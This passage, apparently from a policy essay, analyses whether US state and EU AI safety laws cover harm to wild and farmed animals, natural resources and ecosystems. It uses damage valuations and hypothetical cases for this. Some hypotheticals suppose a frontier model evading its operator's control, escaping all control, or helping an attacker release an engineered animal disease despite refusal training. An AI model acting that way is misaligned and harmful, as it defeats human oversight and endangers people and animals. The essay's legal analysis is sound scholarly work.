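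Nobody owns the high seas or the atmosphere. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no country can claim sovereignty over the high seas, and a whale there has no owner. Section 11-0303 of the New York Environmental Conservation Law includes the "atmospheric environment" of wildlife among the state's resources only to the extent that the state owns or manages it. An incident that destroyed a deep-sea coral field or released a potent greenhouse gas would count as property damage only to the extent that it damaged things with owners, such as houses on a flooded coast.

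### How American law prices damage to nature

American law can put a price on nature even when no one owns it. *Natural Resource Damages Under CERCLA and OPA* (Brighton, Glaser and King, 2024) describes two federal statutes that let governments claim compensation for injured natural resources: the Superfund law of 1980, which covers hazardous substances, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The U.S. Code's *Oil Pollution Liability and Compensation* (2011) defines natural resources to include fish, wildlife, air and water that a government owns, manages, controls or holds in trust. Government trustees can therefore claim compensation for a dead pelican without proving that they own it.

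Under the US Oil Pollution Act, trustees of natural resources can claim the cost of restoring a damaged resource or acquiring an equivalent, the value lost until the resource recovers, and the reasonable cost of assessing the damage. They must spend the money they receive on restoration.

Restoration cost can be far higher than market value. The Interior Department once limited Superfund claims to the lower of the restoration cost and the lost value of people's use of the resource. A federal appeals court struck down this rule in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989). The court noted that if a spill killed a colony of fur seals, the rule would value them at the market price of their pelts, about $15 each.

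Trustees often use habitat equivalency analysis to work out how much restoration to demand. They measure the lost habitat in acre-years and calculate how much new habitat would supply the same amount. If a spill destroys 100 acres of marsh, which provide nothing for ten years and then recover fully, the loss is 1,000 acre-years, or about 879 after discounting future years at the usual 3%. If an acre of new marsh starts to function after ten years and then functions for 50 more, it supplies about 19.7 discounted acre-years. The polluter would have to create about 45 acres, which would cost about $4.5 million at an assumed $100,000 an acre. This calculation doesn't count the birds killed by the oil, unless the trustees prepare a separate one for them.

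Restoration cost does not measure how much people would have paid to prevent the loss. Many people would pay something to keep a coast clean even if they never intended to visit it. Economists call this passive-use value and estimate it through surveys because nobody buys or sells it.

The best-known survey followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, which killed an estimated 250,000 seabirds and 2,800 sea otters. Richard Carson and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill if their household had to pay a one-time tax of a given amount. The median household was willing to pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion across some 91 million households. In 1991 Exxon agreed to pay $900 million to settle the governments' civil claims for natural resource damage.

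These figures concern the same spill, but in the dollars of the time they fall on opposite sides of the states' $1 billion threshold. Neither state adjusts the threshold for inflation. Exxon's $900 million would be roughly $2 billion today, so a similar settlement now would exceed the threshold under either method, if natural resources counted as property.

Critics doubt that such surveys measure a real willingness to pay. In a study that Exxon funded, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to be expressing a general wish to help, with little regard for the number of birds. A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow nevertheless concluded in 1993 that carefully designed surveys could give courts a useful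 starting point. That conclusion seems reasonable for estimating public concern about a spill, but the survey results are a poor guide to how many animals were harmed.

Market prices can give a higher estimate of harm than restoration costs. In *Bengis*, experts put the cost of restoring the lobster fishery at $46.8 million and the market value of the excess catch at $61.9 million.

### Whether a natural resource bill is property damage

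The amount of property damage in the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster depends heavily on what counts as property. In April 2010 the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and injuring 17, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. Under a settlement that a court approved in 2016, BP must pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. Richard Bishop and colleagues (2017) found in a survey that households would pay an average of $153 to prevent a similar spill, or $17.2 billion in total.

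If a frontier model had evaded its operator's control and caused the same blowout, the 28 victims would have been too few to meet the threshold for harm to people, even if every injury were serious. The rig's owner had insured it for $560 million, so the loss of the rig alone would not have exceeded the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Whether the incident was legally a catastrophe would have depended on how much of the remaining damage counted as property damage.

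Damage to boats, private beaches and leased oyster beds would count as property damage. Damage to government-owned marshes and beaches would most likely count too, and the cost of restoring them is a sensible way to measure that damage. The Union Pacific ruling supports including ecological losses on such land. Together, these losses might well exceed $1 billion.

The rest of the natural resource bill is harder to count as property damage, because it compensates the public for wild animals and open water that no one owns in the ordinary sense. The survey figure is harder still to count, because it measures what households would pay to prevent a spill, and most of those households owned nothing that the oil damaged. A developer that included the full $17.2 billion in a risk assessment would go well beyond what the statutes clearly require.

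### How many farm animals add up to $1 billion

Farm animals raise none of these questions about ownership, so they are the easiest animals to compare with the threshold. The prices in the table are round figures based on US markets and federal compensation rates in 2025 and early 2026.

| Animal | Assumed value | Deaths needed to reach $1 billion | Approximate share of US animals of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
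| Steer ready for slaughter | $3,500 | 286,000 | 0.3% of all cattle |
| Pig ready for slaughter | $200 | 5 million | 7% of all pigs |
| Laying hen when eggs are scarce | $17 | 59 million | 20% of hens laying eggs for food |
| Laying hen at the earlier rate | $7 | 143 million | 48% of hens laying eggs for food |

Legislators made 51 deaths or serious injuries an alternative to $1 billion of damage, which implies an exchange rate between people and animals, although they did not intend to set one. Each death or serious injury corresponds to the loss of about 5,600 steers or, at the higher price, more than a million hens.

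The two thresholds are fairly consistent for people. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million when it assessed safety rules. At that value, 51 deaths would come to about $700 million, not far below the property threshold. No federal agency has a comparable figure for a hen's life beyond her value to her owner.

Few single farm accidents would cause property damage close to the $1 billion threshold. In April 2023, an explosion and fire at a Texas dairy killed about 18,000 cows, one of the deadliest barn fires on record in the United States. Even at $3,500 each, the cows would have been worth $63 million, about 6% of the threshold.

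Disease can do far more damage. During the avian influenza outbreak of 2014 and 2015, about 50 million US birds died or were killed to stop the virus spreading. The federal government spent $879 million on its response, but only about $200 million of that was compensation for birds. By December 2024, the outbreak that began in 2022 had affected more than 100 million birds, and the Department of Agriculture had paid farmers more than $1.25 billion in compensation.

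If a frontier model helped someone release an engineered poultry virus, an outbreak of that size could meet the property threshold even if no person died. Farmers' dead flocks would count as lost property, whether the birds died from the virus or were culled under a government order. Lost export sales probably would not count, since future customers are not a farmer's property. Whether the damage met the threshold could therefore depend on how a court treated the cost of cleaning barns, which can exceed the value of the birds.

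The compensation rate for laying hens rose from about $7 to nearly $17 in early 2025, because the outbreak had made eggs scarce. The same number of dead hens would have counted as more than twice as much property damage as a few months earlier, although the harm to each hen was the same.

### What a price leaves out

A farm animal's price mostly reflects the income its owner can expect from it, so the animal's value as lost property does not depend on how it dies. During the recent outbreak, American farms killed some infected flocks with gas or foam, and many others by shutting off the ventilation and heating the barn until the birds died of heatstroke, which can take hours.

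Suffering adds even less to the total if the animal survives. In a hypothetical cyberattack that disables the cooling in poultry barns for a day, 20 million chickens suffer severe heat stress but recover. If each bird loses ten cents' worth of growth, the damage is $2 million, or 0.2% of the threshold. The EU's draft test for serious harm to property similarly gives little weight to suffering when the animal recovers, because it depends on whether the owner can still use the animal as intended.

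An animal's price partly reflects its welfare. Lame cattle sell for less, and a dairy cow with a painful udder infection gives less milk. A pet's injury can cost more than its death. In *Kimes v. Grosser* (2011), a California appeals court allowed the owner of a cat shot with a pellet gun to seek more than $36,000 in veterinary costs, although the cat had almost no market value. About 28,000 similar injuries would add up to $1 billion. But that sum depends on what owners choose to spend, so the same injury to a stray would contribute nothing.

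Some animals have negative value to property owners. A rancher who has lost calves to wolves may be better off if the wolves die, and a grain farmer gains when someone poisons the local mice. A model that helped exterminate such animals could cause immense suffering while raising the value of nearby property.

Rarity raises an animal's price only if someone wants to buy it. The Devils Hole pupfish, a blue fish about an inch long, lives in the wild in a single pool in the Nevada desert, where biologists counted only 38 in the spring of 2025. There is no legal market for the fish, so its rarity doesn't give it a legal market price. If a model's actions killed every fish in the pool, the federal government would still own the pool. The cost of restocking it with captive pupfish could serve as a price, but if the captive fish died too, no amount of money could restore the species.

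## Indirect protection: whether guarding people also guards animals and ecosystems

The state laws do not mention the pupfish, but they might still make it safer. If a developer keeps its model from escaping in order to protect people, the model cannot poison a desert pool either. A defender of human-centred thresholds can build a general argument on this point:

1. An AI disaster grave enough to wreck an ecosystem would also kill or injure many people or destroy a great deal of property.
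2. The precautions that prevent those human losses would prevent the damage to nature too.
3. Animals and ecosystems therefore benefit from the laws, even though the laws do not name them.

The argument that protecting people also protects animals and ecosystems can appeal to people who disagree about ethics, since it does not depend on whether fish feel pain or whether ecosystems matter for their own sake. If the argument is sound, adding animals to the definition of catastrophic risk would create work for developers but do little for the animals.

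### Whether disasters for nature are also disasters for people

*Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2023) gives several reasons to take the first premise seriously. Sick and stressed animals can infect people. Factory farms are often in poor areas, where they pollute the air and water. Poachers may harm both animals and the people who guard them.

The decline of India's vultures shows how strongly human health can depend on wildlife. In the 1990s farmers began giving their cattle diclofenac, a cheap painkiller that poisons vultures when they eat the carcasses of treated animals. Several vulture species lost more than 95% of their numbers. Carcasses then rotted near homes and rivers, and feral dogs multiplied. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated that the collapse led to about 500,000 additional human deaths between 2000 and 2005.

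Other disasters have barely affected people. A skin fungus that does not infect humans has contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species and the probable extinction of 90, according to a 2019 study led by Ben Scheele. In January 2000 a dam at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare in Romania burst and released cyanide into tributaries of the Danube. Hungary reported more than 1,200 tonnes of dead fish. No people died in the spill, and Hungary's claim for compensation was well under $1 billion.

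Even the vulture example is awkward for anyone defending indirect protection. The human deaths came years later, through carcasses, dogs and dirty water, and economists took two decades to count them. The state definition requires harm to be foreseeable and to arise from a single incident. A drug company in 1994 would hardly have called these deaths foreseeable, and they did not arise from a single incident. Harm to animals can therefore lead to human deaths without being covered by the law.

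The defender could reply that AI disasters will be different, because a model powerful enough to destroy an ecosystem could also do great harm to people. This is plausible for a model that has escaped all control, which would probably not limit its damage to ecosystems. It is less convincing for misuse, where an attacker picks the target, and for industrial accidents, where the harm to people depends mostly on who lives downstream.

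### Whether the same precautions protect both

The claim that guarding people also guards animals is strongest for safeguards against biological weapons, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. These safeguards can work whether the intended victims are people or animals. Spreading a disease among animals takes some of the same general skills as spreading one among people, so a model that refuses to teach those skills protects both.

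But developers choose which scenarios to guard against, and those choices determine what they test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's framework, which starts from "a set of catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" and then works out how each could happen. Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would uniquely enable those scenarios. It focused on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons to avoid spreading its efforts across many theoretical risks. That is a sensible way to use a limited team, but it means Meta might never test for a scenario in which only wildlife dies.

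More exact methods could widen this gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, which combines each scenario's likelihood and severity. Suppose a developer estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people and a 1-in-100 chance of an attack that kills a million wild birds. If only human deaths and property damage count, the expected harm is 100 deaths for the first scenario and zero for the second, even though the second is a hundred times as likely.

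More precise safeguards may also give animals less incidental protection. Developers want to block dangerous requests without blocking useful research, and the Code of Practice encourages this. Samwald and colleagues give the example of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A crude filter that refuses most questions about infectious disease would also block some requests for help with attacks on animals, but a filter tuned to threats against people might let those requests through.

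Some evidence suggests that caution about people does not extend to animals. In the travel-agent test by Brazilek and colleagues, leading models from companies with published safety frameworks booked bullfights and similar outings when nobody mentioned welfare. The test provides little evidence about biological weapons, since booking a bullfight is legal and no safeguard was meant to prevent it. But it suggests that developers would have to address animal welfare deliberately. Doing so need not require many resources, because the test already runs on Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations associated with the UK AI Security Institute.

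### Whether protecting people helps animals

The conclusion can fail even where both premises hold, because people sometimes protect themselves at animals' expense. Coghlan and Parker describe a great white shark that conservation scientists had tagged in Western Australia. In 2015 the state government used the tag's signal to issue a kill order to protect swimmers, although the scientists said there was no evidence that the shark had threatened anyone. During outbreaks of bird flu, European governments have ordered farmers to keep free-range hens indoors. The orders protect flocks and farmers' income, and may protect people, but they take away much of what makes a free-range hen's life better than a confined one's.

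Not every human disaster makes things worse for wildlife. A 2015 study of the Belarusian part of the Chernobyl exclusion zone found about as many elk, deer and wild boar as in nature reserves in the region, and more than seven times as many wolves. Radiation may still have harmed individual animals, but the departure of the people seems to have mattered more for their populations.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that it concerns AI disasters, not shark policy, and that nobody expects a poisoned or burning landscape to be good for animals. This reply supports a modest version of the conclusion, that laws that prevent some AI disasters for people will also prevent some harm to animals and ecosystems. It does not show that the laws protect animals and ecosystems enough, particularly from harm that involves no disaster.

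### Five kinds of harm to animals

Coghlan and Parker sort the harm that AI could do to animals into five categories, adapted from the animal welfare scientist David Fraser. They consider harm to individual sentient animals, not to species, and leave open how much it should weigh against human interests.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Intentional harm that is illegal or widely condemned | Poachers hack the tracking data that conservationists collect on endangered animals |
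| Intentional harm that is legal or widely accepted | Farmers use AI to confine animals more closely |
| Unintentional direct harm | An automated system gives animals too much medicine or too little food |
| Unintentional indirect harm | The energy use and electronic waste of AI damage habitats |
| Foregone benefits | Companies do not develop AI that could replace experiments on animals |

Self-driving cars show roughly where indirect protection stops. When Volvo tested its technology in Australia, it had trouble with hopping kangaroos. The company had a strong reason to fix this, because hitting a kangaroo can injure the people in the car. Hitting a lizard or a small bird rarely does, so a carmaker that thinks only of its passengers may program the car to ignore such animals. If that is an oversight, it belongs in the third category, but Coghlan and Parker place it in the second if the company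 does it deliberately, to save time or avoid braking.

The human-centred argument is weakest for this second category, harm that is both intended and lawful. Apart from autonomous weapons, developers rarely design AI to harm people, so laws on AI safety mostly deal with accidents, attacks and loss of control. Deliberate harm to animals, however, is routine. Farmers confine and slaughter them, scientists experiment on them, and conservationists poison some species to save others. Coghlan and Parker note that ecologists are developing traps that recognise feral animals and spray them with poison, and a trap that kills its target this way is working as its owner intended.

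AI could increase this kind of harm within the law, for example on farms that raise chickens for meat. A 2007 EU directive normally limits these farms to 33 kilograms of live birds per square metre, or about 13 birds of 2.5 kilograms each. It allows up to 42 kilograms, or nearly 17 birds, on farms that meet further conditions, including low mortality in at least seven flocks in a row. For a flock slaughtered at 42 days, the limit on mortality is about 3.5%. An AI system that spots illness early could help a farm stay below that limit. Fewer birds would die before slaughter, but the farmer could then lawfully keep more of them in the same space.

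Whether the birds are worse off overall depends partly on what welfare is. A hedonist, for whom only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, might approve of a crowded shed if the system kept the birds comfortable. Someone who thinks a good life also includes things like play and control over one's surroundings would object. If crowding causes distress, both would call it harmful. The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins thinks it is too early to say whether smart farming will be good or bad for animals on balance. Coghlan and Parker suspect it will be bad, because its main aim is cheaper production.

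Some of the categories make weaker objections to the laws than others. A definition of catastrophe can reasonably leave out forgone benefits, since it leaves them out for people too. The examples also come from a selective review of literature up to mid-2022, so they are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it happens.

Adding the environment to a law would not cover all five categories either. When Coghlan and Parker (2024) wrote *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, the AI Act still seemed likely to require providers to assess environmental risks, a duty the final text lacks. They argued that even these assessments would need a further category for animals. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, add that talk of environmental wellbeing "is also compatible with ignoring animal interests". For example, an environmental assessment could miss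 the harm crowding does to poultry, because a crowded shed may pollute no more per bird than a spacious one.

### Two released diseases

Five cases show how the legal definitions apply to these harms. In each case, the AI is, or runs on, a frontier model whose developer is subject to all three laws and has signed the Code of Practice. The California and New York definitions give the same results, so each case has one answer for both states.

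Suppose someone uses a model's expert-level help to release a disease that kills millions of wild birds but does not infect people or poultry. This probably counts as help with a biological weapon under the state definition, so the outcome then depends on the size of the harm. The birds' deaths count toward that harm only if a court accepts the broad reading of state ownership.

Under the EU rules, the provider would probably have to report the deaths as serious harm to the environment, at least if they threatened a protected species. The Code requires the report to name "the victim or affected group", which could include birds. It is less clear whether a model that only answers a question has had an "incident". *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which covers high-risk systems, lists unexpected behaviour as an example of an incident or malfunction. A model that helps an attacker after its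 developer trained it to refuse seems to fit that example. The draft also limits causation to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but a developer that tests for biological misuse would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The provider might never learn that its model was involved.

The systemic-risk rules also apply, though less firmly. The Code's fixed list covers biological "attacks or accidents" and does not say the victims must be human. A signatory must therefore assess the general risk, but it chooses the scenarios and could leave out one in which only birds die. A company outside the Code could argue that the loss of wild birds has no significant impact on the EU market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this market condition a "problematic limitation" and suggests it comes from the Act's basis in internal-market law.

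If the disease kills farm animals instead, they may suffer just as the wild birds did, but the losses count as property damage because the animals have owners. The state definition covers the risk if the foreseeable losses exceed $1 billion. Livestock diseases can cause losses that large without killing any people. In 2001 foot-and-mouth disease, which very rarely infects people, led Britain to slaughter more than six million animals and pay farmers over £1 billion in compensation (more than $1.4 billion at the time).

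The EU rules also cover an outbreak of that size, as well as much smaller ones. The loss of a single farm's flock could be serious harm to property and therefore reportable. The biological risk is on the Code's fixed list, and the effect on the EU market would be obvious from the price of meat or eggs. The human-centred argument works best in this case, although how the animals die makes no difference under either law.

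### A poisoned river

In the earlier example, an AI-controlled chemical plant empties a tank into a river and kills the fish. Whether the state definition covers the spill depends on the model's conduct, and an error is probably not listed conduct, even if the spill also kills 100 people. This undermines the argument for indirect protection, because the definition cannot protect the fish indirectly if it does not cover the human deaths.

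According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. An ecologist could write to the office about the dead fish, but the spill would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

In the EU, the spill is reportable under the Code as serious harm to the environment. Article 73 would require a separate report only if the control system is high-risk, which it probably is not. The two-day deadline could apply if the spill also disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a city's water supply, because the draft guidance lists contamination of water, soil or air as a sign that a disruption is irreversible. In that case, the contamination would matter because it interrupted a service to people.

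The spill probably does not pose a systemic risk. Simpler software could misread the same sensor, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The provider would have to report the dead fish even though it did not have to test for the danger beforehand.

### More profitable and harsher farming

The poultry-management tool that allows more lameness to save space causes harm that is both intended and lawful. If thousands of farms adopt it and stay within the legal limits, the birds are in more pain, chicken gets cheaper and farmers earn more.

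The tool does what its makers said it would, so there is no incident or malfunction. The case also meets none of the elements of the state definition that concern the harm, because it involves no listed conduct, no single incident and no human casualty, and the farmers' property becomes more valuable.

The Code of Practice comes closest to covering the case, because signatories must consider "non-human welfare" when they list possible risks. But the risk probably fails the capability condition, since ordinary software can also calculate that crowding animals is profitable. A systemic risk would be more plausible if a model could run entire farms better than any earlier system.

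The law might still cover part of the harm to animals where it also affects people. Coghlan and colleagues point out that some intensive farming encourages new flu viruses and contributes to climate change. But if a regulator acted on the risk of disease, farms might respond with better filters, more vaccines and stricter separation from wild birds. Those steps would make people safer without reducing crowding among the farmed birds.

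### The energy and water use of many data centres

Hundreds of data centres run AI models around the clock. Together they draw heavily on rivers and groundwater, and some of their electricity comes from fossil fuels. Each site does little damage, but over the years they collectively warm the climate and dry out habitats. Coghlan and Parker classify this as indirect material harm, along with the effects of mining for components and discarding equipment.

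The state definition mentions a developer's "development" of a model, which includes training, but the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the listed things. Using electricity is not on the list, so the resulting heatwaves would not count even if they killed thousands of people. The EU rules on incidents do not cover normal operation either.

The Code's rules on systemic risk list forecasts of energy use as an example of the general information that signatories can gather when they analyse a risk. This applies only once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, and energy use probably fails the capability condition. The AI Act deals with energy mainly through separate duties to document its use.

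### How the definitions compare

| Case | EU incident reporting | EU systemic risk | State definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease that kills only wild birds | Probably reportable, as serious harm to the environment | Probably covered by the Code's biological risk, but signatories may leave out a birds-only scenario | Probably not covered, because wild birds are probably not property |
| Disease that kills farm animals | Reportable, as serious harm to property | Covered by the Code's biological risk | Covered if losses exceed $1 billion |
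| AI-controlled plant that poisons a river | Reportable under the Code; under Article 73 only if the control system is high-risk | Probably not covered, because simpler software could make the same error | Probably not covered, because an error is not listed conduct |
| More profitable and harsher farming | Not reportable, because the system works as intended | Uncertain, but probably not covered, because the risk does not depend on advanced capabilities | Not covered, because there is no listed conduct or property damage |
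| Energy and water use of many data centres | Not reportable, because this is normal operation | Probably not covered, because the harm comes from the computing | Not covered, because there is no single incident or listed conduct |

No published comparison of the EU and US definitions appears to examine what they mean for animals or nature. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites the thresholds that California and New York share, but it is about how to set consistent thresholds for human losses. Coghlan and colleagues discuss the AI Act and the Code, but not the state laws. Parker and Coghlan (2026), in *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, call the law in this area "absent or limited" and are developing a legal framework that would include animal-centred risk assessment.

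The EU rules cover more in the cases of the wild birds and the river, mostly because their definition of a serious incident includes harm to the environment. This idea is not unique to Europe. The draft guidance is meant to align with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States, and the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident also covers environmental harm. The practical gain is smaller than the table may suggest, because a report comes after the animals are dead. Before the harm occurs, a signatory must assess biological risks in general but probably has no duty to consider the river.

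For a large outbreak among farm animals, the laws reach the same result despite their different wording, because both treat the animals as property. The wording also differs for harsher farming, where the Code refers to non-human welfare and the state laws contain nothing similar. A signatory to the Code has to consider the animals' welfare, but it can probably conclude that it doesn't have to do anything to protect them.

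Both approaches fail in the farming and data centre cases, mostly for the same reason. Their reporting rules apply only when something goes wrong, and their prevention rules focus on dangers from the most capable models, but the harm in these cases comes from ordinary, lawful business working as planned. Lowering the state threshold to ten deaths or $10 million would not change either result. A duty would have to apply to normal operation, as the EU's duty to document a model's energy use already does. The AI Act has no similar duty to record a system's effects on animals.
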